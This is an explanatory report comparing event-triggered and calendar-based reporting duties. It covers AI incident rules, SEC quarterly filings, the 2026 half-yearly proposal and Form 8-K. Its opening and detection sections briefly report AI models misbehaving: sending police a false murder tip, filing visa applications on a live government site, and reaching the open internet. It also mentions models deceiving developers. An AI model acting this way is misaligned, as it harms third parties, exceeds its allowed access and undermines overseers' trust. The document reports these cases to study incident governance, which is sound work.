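# Event-triggered and calendar-based reporting duties for regulated firms and AI developers

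## Reports set by the calendar and reports set by events

On 18 July 2026 an AI model made by the US developer Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

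A calendar-based duty requires a firm to report on fixed dates, such as every quarter, whether or not anything has happened. For example, listed US companies file a quarterly report, Form 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An event-triggered duty requires a firm to report within a set time after a specified event. The same companies must disclose events such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a chief executive on Form 8-K, and the deadline for most events is four business days.

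Advance notice is an event-triggered report that a firm must make before it does something, such as starting a training run (the computation that produces an AI model). The trigger is the firm's own plan, so the firm will almost certainly know about it. Incident reports are harder to make promptly, because much of the delay can come before the firm knows it has anything to report.

### The parts of a duty

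Whoever writes a reporting rule has to settle its trigger, clock, recipient, content, follow-up and penalty.

The trigger is the event or threshold, as the rule defines it, that creates the duty to report. For a calendar-based duty the trigger is a date, so it is clear when the duty applies. Whether an event-triggered duty applies depends mostly on how the rule defines the event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in recent AI laws. The EU's AI Act mostly covers harm that has already happened. California's law on frontier AI also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has yet been harmed. Rules differ most over near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. International civil aviation rules have long required investigation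 of near misses on a no-blame principle (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026).

The clock is the time allowed for the report and the moment that time starts to run. Legislators often allow less time for worse events. The AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. The starting moment can matter more than the number of days, since a two-day clock that starts when the firm finishes an investigation may produce a later report than a fifteen-day clock that starts when an engineer first sees the problem.

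The recipient may be a regulator, a police force, the people affected, investors or the public, and a single event can require reports to several of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends requiring more supporting documents for more severe incidents, which allows a short early notice for a small event. After the report, the firm may owe updates or an analysis of causes, and the recipient may share or publish the information, audit the firm or take action against it.

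AI rules often set no penalty for failing to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions that state both a reporting period and a consequence for failing to report, two of them from the EU. For comparison, it cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which combines a 72-hour deadline with a named authority and fines. In October 2026, a White House task force told AI companies that disclosing incidents was a national security obligation, but its statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to an Axios report relayed by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

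Adding a penalty can discourage reporting, though. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They separate two goals of a reporting system, learning from failures and holding firms to account. Few systems pursue both, because the goals require conflicting designs. People who expect a fine will not volunteer a report, but a careless firm has little reason to change if it is never punished.

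### From the event to the public

There are up to six steps from an event to public knowledge of it: the event occurs, the firm detects it, the firm decides that it is reportable, the firm tells the regulator, the firm tells those affected, and somebody publishes it. The order can vary. An outsider may notice the event before the firm does, and a newspaper may publish it before the regulator hears of it.

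Detection delay is the time between an event and the firm's discovery of it. Notification delay is the time between discovery and the firm's report to a given recipient, so a firm can have one notification delay for its regulator and another for the people it has harmed. In the Philadelphia case, the detection delay was 72 days and the notification delay to the police was nine. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) finds at least three different clocks in that episode. Anthropic would have met a ten-day limit running from discovery, but that limit would not have covered the 72 days before discovery.

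Even the date of an event can be unclear. A model that Anthropic was testing filed one visa application on a live State Department website in May 2026 and another 19 in August. Most rules do not contain a definition that would settle whether that makes one event or twenty, or whether the detection delay starts in May or in August. Sidhu and colleagues list when an AI incident begins and ends as an open problem.

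Whether a firm detects an event depends on how hard it looks and who else is looking. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Firms find some events only by going back through their records. Anthropic had to scan 481 million transcripts to find four cases of models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

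The step outsiders can see least is the firm's decision that an event qualifies. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that AI companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report. A firm can spend weeks deciding whether an odd episode meets a legal definition, and if the reporting deadline runs only from that decision, those weeks do not count. Publication may then follow quickly. When Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on a Wednesday, it also told them that it would publish a report that Friday (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

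### A calculation of what the timing is worth

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the choice between the two duties matters. Suppose a single number measures a firm's true condition, such as its accumulated losses or a safety score for its systems. The number drifts randomly up or down with a variance of s² per day, so after t days its expected squared distance from the starting point is s²t. The regulator sees the number only in reports, and between reports it assumes that the last reported value still holds. The regulator's squared error is the square of the gap between that value and the true one.

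Take a report every T days. The expected squared error is zero on the day of the report and rises in a straight line to s²T just before the next one. The average height of that line is half its final height:

average squared error with calendar reports = s²T/2.

The firm could instead report whenever the number has moved a distance d, in either direction, from the last reported value. The expected squared distance grows by s² a day and equals d² when the firm reports, so the average gap between reports is d²/s² days. For a fair comparison, the average number of reports should be the same as before, so the average gap must equal T, which gives d² = s²T.

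It remains to find how large the error is on a typical day. After each report the error starts again at zero, wanders, and on reaching d or −d triggers the next report, which returns it to zero. In the long run the share of time that the error spends near each value x settles into a fixed curve. For a pure random drift this curve has to be straight everywhere except at zero, where the process restarts, because a bend anywhere else would mean that time spent near that value was still rising or falling. The curve also has to reach zero at d and −d. So it is a triangle with its peak in the middle, f(x) = (d − |x|)/d², and the average of x² over that triangle is d²/6. Putting in d² = s²T gives

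average squared error with event reports = s²T/6.

For the same number of reports, event-triggered reporting gives the regulator one third the average squared error of calendar-based reporting. Under a calendar, firms file reports in quarters when nothing changed, and the regulator has to wait in quarters when a lot did.

The result comes from control engineering. Åström and Bernhardsson derived it in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (1999) for a controller that pushes a drifting machine back to zero, either at regular intervals or whenever the machine strays too far. Their *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (2002), the paper engineers usually cite, credited event-based control with better performance "for some simple systems". The ratio is three when both schemes reset the error to zero, which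 resembles reporting because a report resets the regulator's error. The larger ratio for which their papers are sometimes remembered, 4.7, compares event-based pushes with a conventional controller that holds a steady correction between samples. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (2017) later proved that the best event-based scheme always beats the periodic one for this kind of drift, including when several quantities drift at once.

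Real reports arrive late. If the regulator's information is always D days old, the number has had D more days to drift. That drift is independent of earlier drift, so it adds s²D to the average squared error. The comparison below assumes that T is 91 days (a quarter), that the quarterly report takes 40 days to file, as larger listed US companies are allowed for Form 10-Q, and that the event report takes six days, roughly four business days plus a weekend. Errors are in units of s².

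| Assumed delays | Quarterly report | Event report | Quarterly error divided by event error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Filing time of 40 days (quarterly) and 6 days (event) | 85.5 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| The same, plus a detection delay of 60 days on both | 145.5 | 81.2 | 1.8 |
| The same filing times, with a detection delay of 72 days on the event report only | 85.5 | 93.2 | 0.9 |

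The regulator would have an error of 85.5 if it knew the firm's exact condition as of 85.5 days ago and nothing since. With event reports, its knowledge is in effect about three weeks old.

The gap between 85.5 and 21.2 is 64.3, of which the trigger accounts for 30.3 and the shorter filing time for 34, or slightly more than half. A regulator could therefore narrow the gap somewhat by shortening the deadline for the quarterly report, but only up to a point, since a firm needs time to close and check its accounts.

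A 60-day detection delay raises the error of both reports by 60 days. The absolute gap stays at 64.3 days, but the event report goes from four times as accurate as the calendar report to less than twice as accurate. No change to the filing deadline can restore the lost advantage, because even a report filed immediately on detection would describe an event that was two months old.

Assuming the same detection delay for both reports arguably favors the event report, because closing the books each quarter forces a firm to review them. The last row of the table assumes that this review catches everything by the quarter's end, while the firm's day-to-day monitoring runs 72 days behind, as in Philadelphia. The quarterly report then comes out ahead, and the two break even when day-to-day monitoring lags the quarterly review by a little over 64 days. This row deserves limited weight, since a quarterly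 review catches only what its form covers, and it is doubtful that any form in use would have turned up one false tip on a police website.

### What the calculation assumes

The factor of three depends on the firm monitoring its condition constantly, reporting honestly, and working under a trigger that measures the right thing.

Constant watching is the easiest of these to relax. Åström and Bernhardsson found that a controller that checks at regular intervals does nearly as well as one that watches all the time, as long as the interval is short compared with the average gap between actions. A firm that looks every few days for a change that usually takes three months to build up therefore loses little. The problem is firms that don't look at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists as a benefit of event reporting that firms bear a reporting cost only when an adverse event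 occurs. That is true of the cost of writing reports, but watching costs money every day, and a firm can save that money by not watching without missing any deadline, at least where the clock runs from discovery.

Whether a firm reports honestly depends on its incentives as much as its character. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. A firm worried about this can avoid or delay a report without lying, by reading the definition of a reportable event narrowly or taking another week for legal review.

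In the calculation, the trigger is the same quantity the regulator cares about, which is seldom true of real rules. A threshold set in deaths or dollars works for an explosion but works badly when a product does a little harm to each of many people, none of whom reaches the threshold alone. Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count such harm from a single AI model, and they note that the firm may be unable to detect it, in which case its discovery depends entirely on complaints from the people affected. If the trigger tracks the wrong quantity, the regulator's error will grow without limit even if the firm reports every triggering event on the day it happens.

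Assuming a random drift also matters, but it probably does not overstate the benefit of event reports. Åström and Bernhardsson found a larger gain where the system tends to move further and further from its starting point, as a firm's troubles may when losses lead to further losses. Many of the events that concern regulators are sudden jumps. If a firm's condition changes only by jumps, and each jump is big enough to trigger a report, the regulator's error between reports falls to zero, and the only remaining problem is the delay in detecting and reporting each jump.

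### What silence means

Under the assumptions above, with T at 91 days, the trigger distance d is about 9.5s. A regulator that has received no new report therefore knows that the firm's number is within 9.5s of the last reported value, apart from any movement during the few days a report takes to arrive. With quarterly reports, there is roughly a one-in-three chance by the day before the next quarter's end that the number has already moved further than that, and the regulator has no way to tell.

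Luo, Ephremides and Pappas (2026) analyse this formally in *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information*. The absence of a report shows that the triggering event has not occurred, which limits where the process can have gone. How much this helps the receiver depends on the reporting rule. If a move of the same size in either direction triggers a report, the best estimate stays at the last reported value however long the silence lasts, so the regulator in the calculation could not have done better. Luo and colleagues also study a sender that reports only new records, meaning values that pass the highest or lowest yet reported by a set margin. Under that rule, the best estimate changes as the silence lengthens. If the last report was a record high and nothing follows, the process has probably moved back towards the middle of its known range. In the long run, a receiver that allows for this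 has an average squared error 82% smaller than one that keeps assuming the last reported value.

How much a regulator can infer from silence depends on how reliably the firm finds and reports events. Suppose a reportable event happens in one quarter out of ten. If the firm finds and reports every event, a silent quarter means there was none. If it finds and reports half of them, the chance that a silent quarter hides an event is one in nineteen. If it finds or reports none, the chance is still one in ten, so the regulator has learned nothing. The regulator cannot tell from silence alone which kind of firm it is dealing with. The 81 days in which the Philadelphia police heard nothing about the false tip are consistent with any of the three.

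When several parties can see and report the same event, analysts can estimate how many events go unreported. Wei and Heim describe a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and staff of the FAA's air traffic arm supplied 7% of the reports in the database. Outsiders can rarely see events inside a single company's computers, so it is harder to estimate how many of those go unreported.

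### What a calendar adds

The main strength of a calendar-based duty is that it makes a firm check on a set date, even if the firm has noticed nothing. US workplace safety rules, for example, require employers to keep a log of injuries and summarise it on a standard form after the end of each year. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), confirms that this applies even to an employer with no recordable cases. The employer must still check the log, have a company executive sign the summary, and post it from 1 February to 30 April. The text of the rule, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, requires a review as extensive as necessary to make sure that the entries are complete and correct. An employer with no cases has to enter zeros.

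A signed form reporting zero incidents is more useful than no report, because the signer has checked, or has claimed to have checked, and that claim can turn out to be false. Missed calendar reports are also easier to spot. If a firm must post a summary by 1 February, an inspector can see on 2 February whether it has done so. When a firm sends no event report, the inspector can't tell from that alone whether it had nothing to report or failed to report something.

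The form also includes the average number of employees and the total hours they worked. With those figures, a regulator can convert the injury count into a rate and compare a small employer with a large one, or this year with last. A regulator can't do this with event reports alone. If a firm sends twice as many event reports as it did a year ago, its products may have become more dangerous, more people may be using them, or the firm may have bought better monitoring.

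Calendar-based reports are slower. With the quarterly dates used above, an event on the first day of a quarter reaches the regulator 131 days later. A regulator can ask for both kinds of report, with prompt reports of stated events and, at the end of each quarter, a signed list of every such event in the period or a signed statement that there were none. The extra page takes the firm little work if it has been watching for these events. If it hasn't, having to sign gives someone at the firm a reason to start.

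## Quarterly company reports and the proposal to make them half-yearly

A company listed in the United States files four periodic reports a year with the SEC: three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q and an annual report on Form 10-K, which also covers the last quarter. Form 10-Q is due 40 days after the quarter ends for larger companies and 45 days for smaller ones. Form 10-K is due 60, 75 or 90 days after the fiscal year ends, depending on the company's size.

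A Form 10-Q contains the quarter's financial statements and management's explanation of what changed and why. Most companies must also report legal proceedings, some kinds of default, and any material change in their risks or their internal financial controls. A change is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The chief executive and the chief financial officer each certify the report, so someone senior has to check it by a set date, as with the yearly injury summary under workplace safety rules. An outside accountant reviews the quarterly statements, looking only for material corrections they need. The annual accounts instead get a full audit, in which the accountant gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly.

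### How the cycle became quarterly

The SEC has required annual reports since 1935 and reports of certain events, on Form 8-K, since 1936. Its rules for reports between the annual ones have changed several times, according to *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the release that sets out the current proposal. The SEC required some companies to report their sales every quarter from 1946 until 1953. In 1955 it introduced a half-yearly report, Form 9-K, which required a few lines of the income statement, such as sales, tax and net income, but not a detailed balance sheet, a cash flow statement or any commentary. Form 10-Q replaced it in 1970, and companies have reported quarterly ever since.

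The 1970 decision to require quarterly reports was partly a choice of calendar reports over event reports. Companies then had until ten days after the end of the month to report an event on Form 8-K, so news from 1 March might not reach the SEC until 10 April. A study group under Commissioner Francis Wheat concluded that a regular quarterly report would be more useful than these irregular filings. In its 1969 report, the group also considered making companies file as soon as a reportable event happened, but rejected the idea as unduly burdensome because the stock exchanges already had policies on prompt disclosure (SEC, 1969). The SEC proposed abolishing Form 8-K that year, but the form survived.

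### The 2026 proposal

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting any company that files Form 10-Q replace its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. Form 10-S would require the same information as Form 10-Q, but for a six-month period, with the same accountant's review and the same deadlines of 40 or 45 days. The annual report would cover the second half of the year.

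A company would choose half-yearly reports by ticking a box on the cover of its Form 10-K, and the choice would bind it for that fiscal year. It would have to tick the box again each year, because a blank box would return it to quarterly reports. Investors might get little warning, since a company could tick the box in March 2027 and skip the report it would otherwise owe in May. The table shows the deadlines for a large company whose fiscal year is the calendar year.

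| Period ends | Quarterly filer | Half-yearly filer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | Form 10-Q by 10 May | No report |
| 30 June 2027 | Form 10-Q by 9 August | Form 10-S by 9 August |
| 30 September 2027 | Form 10-Q by 9 November | No report |
| 31 December 2027 | Form 10-K by 29 February 2028 | Form 10-K by 29 February 2028 |

A downturn in the company's business on 1 July 2027 would have to show in its filings within 131 days under quarterly reporting and within 243 days under half-yearly reporting. In the earlier calculation for a randomly drifting number, doubling the interval between reports and keeping the 40-day filing time raises the average squared error by about half, from 85.5 to 131.

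The European Union and the United Kingdom dropped mandatory quarterly reports in the 2010s, and Japan enacted a similar change in 2024. In the United States, half-yearly reporting was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) set out the objections of a group of Wharton professors, who think the SEC has overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

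### The arguments over cost and choice

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants more companies to go public and stay public. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026), he argued that rigid rules have kept companies and their investors from settling on the reporting frequency that suits them. According to *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's summary of the public comments, supporters mainly argue that half-yearly reports would cost less and relieve the pressure for short-term results, and that companies whose investors want quarterly reports could go on filing them.

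The SEC estimates that three Forms 10-Q cost a company about $330,000 a year and that one Form 10-S would cost about $132,000, a saving of $198,000. Actual costs vary widely between companies. In a 2019 Nasdaq survey, 151 companies reported that quarterly reporting cost them $334,698 a quarter on average, but the median was $75,000, so a few companies with very high costs raised the average.

Many companies might not save much by reporting half-yearly, because they would do most of the work anyway. Commenters pointed out to the SEC that managers and boards use quarterly figures and that lenders often require them by contract. Banks that sell a company's new securities also usually want an accountant's assurance about recent figures, and accountants can give the customary form of that assurance only within 135 days of the end of the last period audited or reviewed. A half-yearly filer whose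 last reviewed period ended in June would be past that limit by early December and would need an extra review to sell shares then.

Cheaper reporting also seems unlikely to bring many more companies to the stock market. The SEC cites an estimate by Ewens and colleagues (2024) that regulatory costs may account for only about 7% of the fall since 2000 in companies' likelihood of going public. They give more weight to other causes, such as the abundance of private equity money.

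The SEC received more than 200,000 comments on the proposal, the most it has ever had (Tolomia, 2026, *Investors are flooding the SEC with complaints about its plan*). Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, used AI models to classify the letters. By 8 August, he had found that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original letters opposed the change (Roland, 2026, *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*). Misclassification is unlikely to explain the result, because a second company's model gave the same classification for 96% of 137 early letters (Zach, 2026, *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker (S7-2026-15)*).

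The number of letters is a poor guide to the proposal's merits, though, because most came from individuals and many were templates with no analysis. C. Aubrey Smith Center's *Comment letter analyses* (2026) examined an early sample of 310 letters and found that 89% objected, but only 40% of the 30 it judged substantive did. Companies have tended to view half-yearly reporting more favorably than individual investors have. In Nasdaq's 2019 survey, 75% of 183 listed companies thought it would benefit them or their investors. Atkins has attributed the letters to "a misunderstanding" of the proposal, according to *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page from the opponents' campaign, Keep It Quarterly.

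The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), whose members manage about $5.2 trillion, also opposes the rule. Accountants object that it would remove two of the three interim reviews each year, and that those reviews catch errors before the annual audit. The SEC accepts that fewer reviews could delay the discovery of misstatements, particularly at smaller companies with few accounting staff.

### Whether frequent reports shorten managers' horizons

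*How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia, Sapra and colleagues, 2014) presents the theoretical case for less frequent reports. The paper is a mathematical model, so it has no sample or measured effect. To illustrate the mechanism, suppose a manager can choose between two projects that cost the same. The patient project earns 1 in the first quarter and 11 in the second, while the quick project earns 6 and then 2. Investors see the company's reported earnings but not which project the manager picked.

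With quarterly reports, the patient project's first report shows earnings of 1, much like a failing business, and the share price falls. A manager who cares about the price then, perhaps because they plan to sell shares, will pick the quick project, and the company will earn 8 instead of 12. With half-yearly reports, investors see only the total of 12 or 8, so the manager has no reason to avoid the patient project.

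Early reports also have a benefit in the model, because they expose managers who invest in projects that will never pay off, and the fear of exposure deters such investments. Gigler and colleagues derive the conditions under which this deterrent outweighs the harm from short-termism and those under which it doesn't. The theory alone therefore can't settle whether quarterly reports are too frequent.

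Managers do face this pressure. The SEC cites a 2005 survey by Graham and colleagues in which 78% of 400 executives said they would give up at least a little long-term value to make earnings look smoother. But moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports would help only with projects that pay off within about six months. If the long-term project in the example took five years to pay off, the company's half-yearly report would look as bad as its quarterly one. The SEC concedes that less frequent reports are unlikely to change decisions about profits five or ten years away, and that executive pay and companies' own earnings forecasts may matter more.

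*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) examines how more frequent reporting affected investment by US companies. Between 1950 and 1970, companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports at different times. The paper compares the change in investment at companies that had begun to report more often with the change over the same years at companies that had not. Investment fell at the companies that reported more often, by an amount the paper describes as economically large.

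A fall in investment does not by itself show which half of the theory is right, since managers could be dropping bad projects or good ones. Kraft and colleagues ran further tests and concluded that short-termism was the better explanation. Their result is the strongest evidence for the SEC's proposal, but it comes from companies that began reporting more often over half a century ago. A company that now switches to half-yearly reports would still have quarterly accounts, analysts and lenders, so its managers may feel much the same pressure as before.

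More recently, the United Kingdom began requiring listed companies to publish interim statements between their half-yearly reports in 2007, then dropped the requirement in November 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal studied both changes in *The Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (2017) and found little effect on companies' investment. Goodwin notes that the SEC also cites similar evidence from Singapore. Many commenters, however, point to lower trading volumes and less transparent markets in the two countries.

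Two features of the UK case probably weakened any effect. The interim statements could be mostly narrative and contained far less than a Form 10-Q, so companies had less to gain or lose from them. Also, fewer than 10% of UK companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015. The SEC takes "quarterly reports" here to mean voluntary earnings announcements, since companies no longer had any quarterly report to file. Because so few companies stopped, researchers can learn little from the UK about the effects of stopping. That count was taken only about a year after the change, though, and more companies may have stopped later.

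### What insiders know between reports

Less frequent reports may lengthen managers' horizons, but they also lengthen the time in which insiders know more than outsiders. *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity* (Fu, Kraft and Zhang, 2012) uses hand-collected data on how often US companies reported from 1951 to 1973. Companies that reported more often had smaller information gaps among investors and a lower cost of equity, which is the return that shareholders demand for holding the shares. Companies that choose to report often may differ in other ways from those that don't, but the result also held for changes in frequency that the rules had forced on companies.

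The studies by Fu and colleagues and by Kraft and colleagues cover roughly the same decades. Cheaper equity should encourage a company to invest more, so if both results are right, the pressure on managers must have been strong enough to outweigh this incentive. Under the 2026 proposal, the same company could therefore plan further ahead but pay more for capital, and nobody can reliably predict which effect would be larger for a given company.

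According to the SEC's summary, Robert Stoumbos (2023) found that the information gap grows steadily after each earnings announcement and shrinks when the next one comes. Half-yearly reporting makes little difference for the first three months but widens the gap in the next three, when a quarterly reporter would already have issued new figures.

Between reports, insiders can profit by trading on information the public doesn't have yet. Many companies guard against this by barring directors and staff from trading during closed periods, which they set around the quarterly cycle. If they reported half-yearly, they would have to lengthen the closed periods or let insiders trade with a larger advantage. Some companies may keep reporting quarterly just because their staff want more frequent chances to sell.

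Outside investors have sources of information besides company reports. Analysts follow the large companies closely, and some funds buy satellite images of retailers. But Katona and colleagues (2025), whom the SEC cites, found that investors with access to such images gained an edge over other investors, with little sign that share prices reflected the information any faster. The investors who depend most on quarterly reports are therefore those who can't afford substitutes, which may help explain why so many individuals wrote to the SEC.

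### More weight on current reports

To answer these worries, the SEC relies heavily on Form 8-K, the event-triggered report described in the next section. Companies now have far less time to disclose an event than when they last filed half-yearly reports, and they must disclose more kinds of events. The SEC argues that investors are much better informed between reports than they were before 1970, and that is hard to dispute for sudden events.

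The case for relying on event reports is clearest for a young biotechnology company with no revenue. Its share price moves mainly on trial results and regulators' decisions, which the company discloses as they happen, while its quarterly accounts mostly show how fast it is spending money. Investors would lose little information if it published two fewer sets of accounts a year.

Form 8-K works much less well for gradual change. Suppose a retailer's sales fall by 1% a month. No single month's fall is likely to count as an event, and no item on the form requires a company to announce that business is getting worse. One item covers quarterly results, but only once the company has chosen to announce them, so a company that stopped announcing them would have nothing to file under it. Regulation FD, the SEC rule against giving material news only to selected investors, doesn't require disclosure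 here either, because a company that tells nobody hasn't broken it.

Some contents of Form 10-Q, including debt defaults and sales of unregistered securities, have a counterpart on Form 8-K. Others, such as management's commentary and changes in risk factors, belong to the periodic report. Half-yearly reporting would therefore leave more to a company's judgment about what is important enough to disclose early. In a quarterly report, the company has to publish the figures whether or not it thinks they matter.

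The proposal's effect would depend on what companies chose to report voluntarily. Rice Business notes that Form 10-Q rarely breaks earnings news, because companies have usually announced their results already. The form is useful because it gives investors a standard, reviewed record that they can compare across companies. If US companies behaved as UK companies did in 2015, most would keep announcing quarterly results on Form 8-K, and investors would still get the headline figures on time. But companies would not have to prepare those figures under the usual accounting rules, have an accountant review them or have the chief executive certify them.

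### Findings that depend on investors

Much of this evidence is about share prices, so only part of it applies to a regulator that uses reports to prevent injuries or accidents. The finding on the cost of equity has no counterpart in safety reporting. The theory of short-termism does not apply in its original form either, because managers in the model fear a fall in the share price, and a confidential report to a safety regulator does not move the price. A similar problem could still arise if the regulator punished every bad figure, since a firm might then delay tests that could find a fault until after the reporting date. Public reports also give competitors useful information, which confidential reports largely avoid.

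The information gap also grows between safety reports, and this may be worse for a regulator than for investors. Investors in a large company can draw on analysts, journalists and price movements between reports. A safety regulator often has only what the firm sends, so doubling the interval would remove a larger share of its information. The benefit of regular checking should also apply to safety reporting, whoever reads the results.

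Letting each company choose how often it reports makes sense only if somebody can penalise a bad choice. Investors can do this by selling their shares, which raises the company's cost of capital. But the SEC acknowledges that managers may prefer to hide bad news, and that a company has little reason to consider how reporting less harms investors in other companies. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Should Directors Control Reporting Frequency?* argues that, for these reasons, a listed company should need its public investors' approval before it reports less often. The people an unsafe product might injure usually have no shares to sell and no vote on reporting, so a safety regulator has more reason than the SEC to set the interval itself.

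## Form 8-K: company news within four business days

Form 8-K lists numbered items, each covering one kind of event, and companies have four business days to file for most of them. The SEC's case for half-yearly reports depends partly on how well the form works.

### Bright lines and judgement

A company must file a Form 8-K only for the events on the form's list. It may report other news under Item 8.01, which is voluntary and has no deadline. The SEC's investor guide, *How to Read an 8-K*, describes this item as the place for anything a company believes is important that the rest of the form does not require. Item 7.01 lets a company use the form to comply with Regulation FD, and that report may be due in less than four business days. *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, lists other exceptions to the four-day deadline. For example, when shareholders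 may nominate directors, the four business days run from the day the company determines the expected date of the meeting.

Some items have a bright-line trigger, a fact that any two people checking it would agree on, such as a chief executive's resignation. A few of these triggers are numerical. A company must report a private sale of shares once it reaches 1% of the shares of that class, or 5% for smaller companies, and generally must report buying a business if the price exceeds 10% of its total assets.

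Other items apply only if the event is material. A company that takes out a five-year bank loan must report it if the loan is material. A retail chain that signs a lease for one more store generally doesn't have to report it, because the lease is ordinary business. A lease on a warehouse that would double the chain's warehouse capacity is a harder case, and the company has four business days to decide whether it must report the lease.

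| Event | What starts the clock | Protection if the report is late |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive leaves (Item 5.02) | Resignation, retirement or dismissal | No |
| Auditor warns that past accounts are unreliable (4.02(b)) | The auditor's advice or notice | No |
| Company finds that past accounts are unreliable (4.02(a)) | The company's own conclusion | Yes |
| An asset loses much of its value (2.06) | The company's conclusion that it must take a material charge | Yes |
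| Company signs a major contract (1.01) | An enforceable agreement | Yes |

Items 4.02(a) and 4.02(b) cover accounts that investors should no longer trust. If the auditor raises the problem, the four business days start when the company receives the warning. If the company's own staff find the error, the period starts only when the board or an authorised officer concludes that the accounts are unreliable.

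Companies told the SEC that a restructuring happens over time and has no exact date. The SEC replied that tying the report to a decision by the board or by officers made the timing precise enough. However, this trigger doesn't limit how long a company can take to reach that decision.

Under Item 2.03, however, not knowing about a debt can delay the deadline by at most four business days. This limit applies when a company becomes liable for a debt through a transaction to which it is not a party, for instance when a business it has guaranteed borrows money. The four business days for filing then start when an executive officer learns of the debt or on the fourth business day after it arises, whichever is earlier.

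### Filed, furnished and late

Most information on Form 8-K counts as "filed", so investors who relied on a false statement in it can sue under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act. FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K* explains that earnings announcements and Regulation FD disclosures are instead "furnished" unless the company chooses to file them. Furnished information carries less legal risk for the company because Section 18 does not apply to it, although the general ban on securities fraud does.

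The SEC can take action against a company that files any Form 8-K item late. For most bright-line items, the company also loses the use of Form S-3 for 12 months. This short registration form lets established companies sell new securities quickly, so losing it can be expensive. Investors may also argue that the company's silence was fraudulent.

The SEC removed the last two risks for seven items, reasoning that managers might have to judge materiality quickly. These items cover signing or ending a major contract, taking on a material debt, an event that makes a debt due early, restructuring costs, impairments (write-downs of assets that have lost value), and the company's own conclusion that its past accounts are wrong.

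This protection covers only a failure to file. It does not cover false statements in a report, or a company that trades its own shares while withholding the news. A company must also file its missing reports before it can use Form S-3. The protection against fraud claims ends when the periodic report covering the event is due, and that report must include the missing news.

The last limit would loosen if companies could report half-yearly. For an event on 1 July 2027, the large company in the earlier table of deadlines would lose its protection on 9 November 2027 if it filed quarterly, but not until 29 February 2028 if it filed half-yearly, unless the SEC changed the link between the protection and the reporting deadline.

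### One filing, day by day

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer sells most of its output to one customer under a long-term contract. On Wednesday 4 November 2026, the customer sends formal notice that it is ending the contract early, as the contract allows.

Item 1.02 covers the end of a material contract. The manufacturer did not have to report while the two sides were still discussing ending it. It also did not have to report if it believed in good faith that the contract was still in force, unless it had received a termination notice that followed the contract's terms.

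On Thursday the company's lawyers consider whether the contract is material, which is easy to judge here, and whether its loss triggers any other reporting duties. A bank may now be entitled to demand early repayment of a loan, which would fall under Item 2.04. If the board decides to close a factory, that is a separate event under Item 2.05 with its own deadline of four business days.

On Friday and Monday they draft the report, which must give the date, the parties, the main terms, the circumstances and any penalty the company has to pay. It does not have to analyse how the loss will affect the business, as long as leaving that out does not make the rest misleading.

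The deadline is 5:30 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 10 November. The company submits the report to EDGAR, the SEC's public online database, which publishes it within one business day. The cover gives the date of the earliest event reported, 4 November, so readers can see that the news took six days to come out.

If the manufacturer misses the deadline, it can still use Form S-3 once it files the late report, and the failure to file cannot by itself support a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5 until the company's annual report is due on 1 March 2027. If its chief executive had resigned on 4 November instead, the deadline would have been the same, but a late report would have cost the company its access to Form S-3 for a year.

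### The 2004 reform

The form took most of its present shape in 2004. Until then it required companies to report only nine kinds of event, within five business days or 15 calendar days depending on the event. A company could leave most other news until its next quarterly report.

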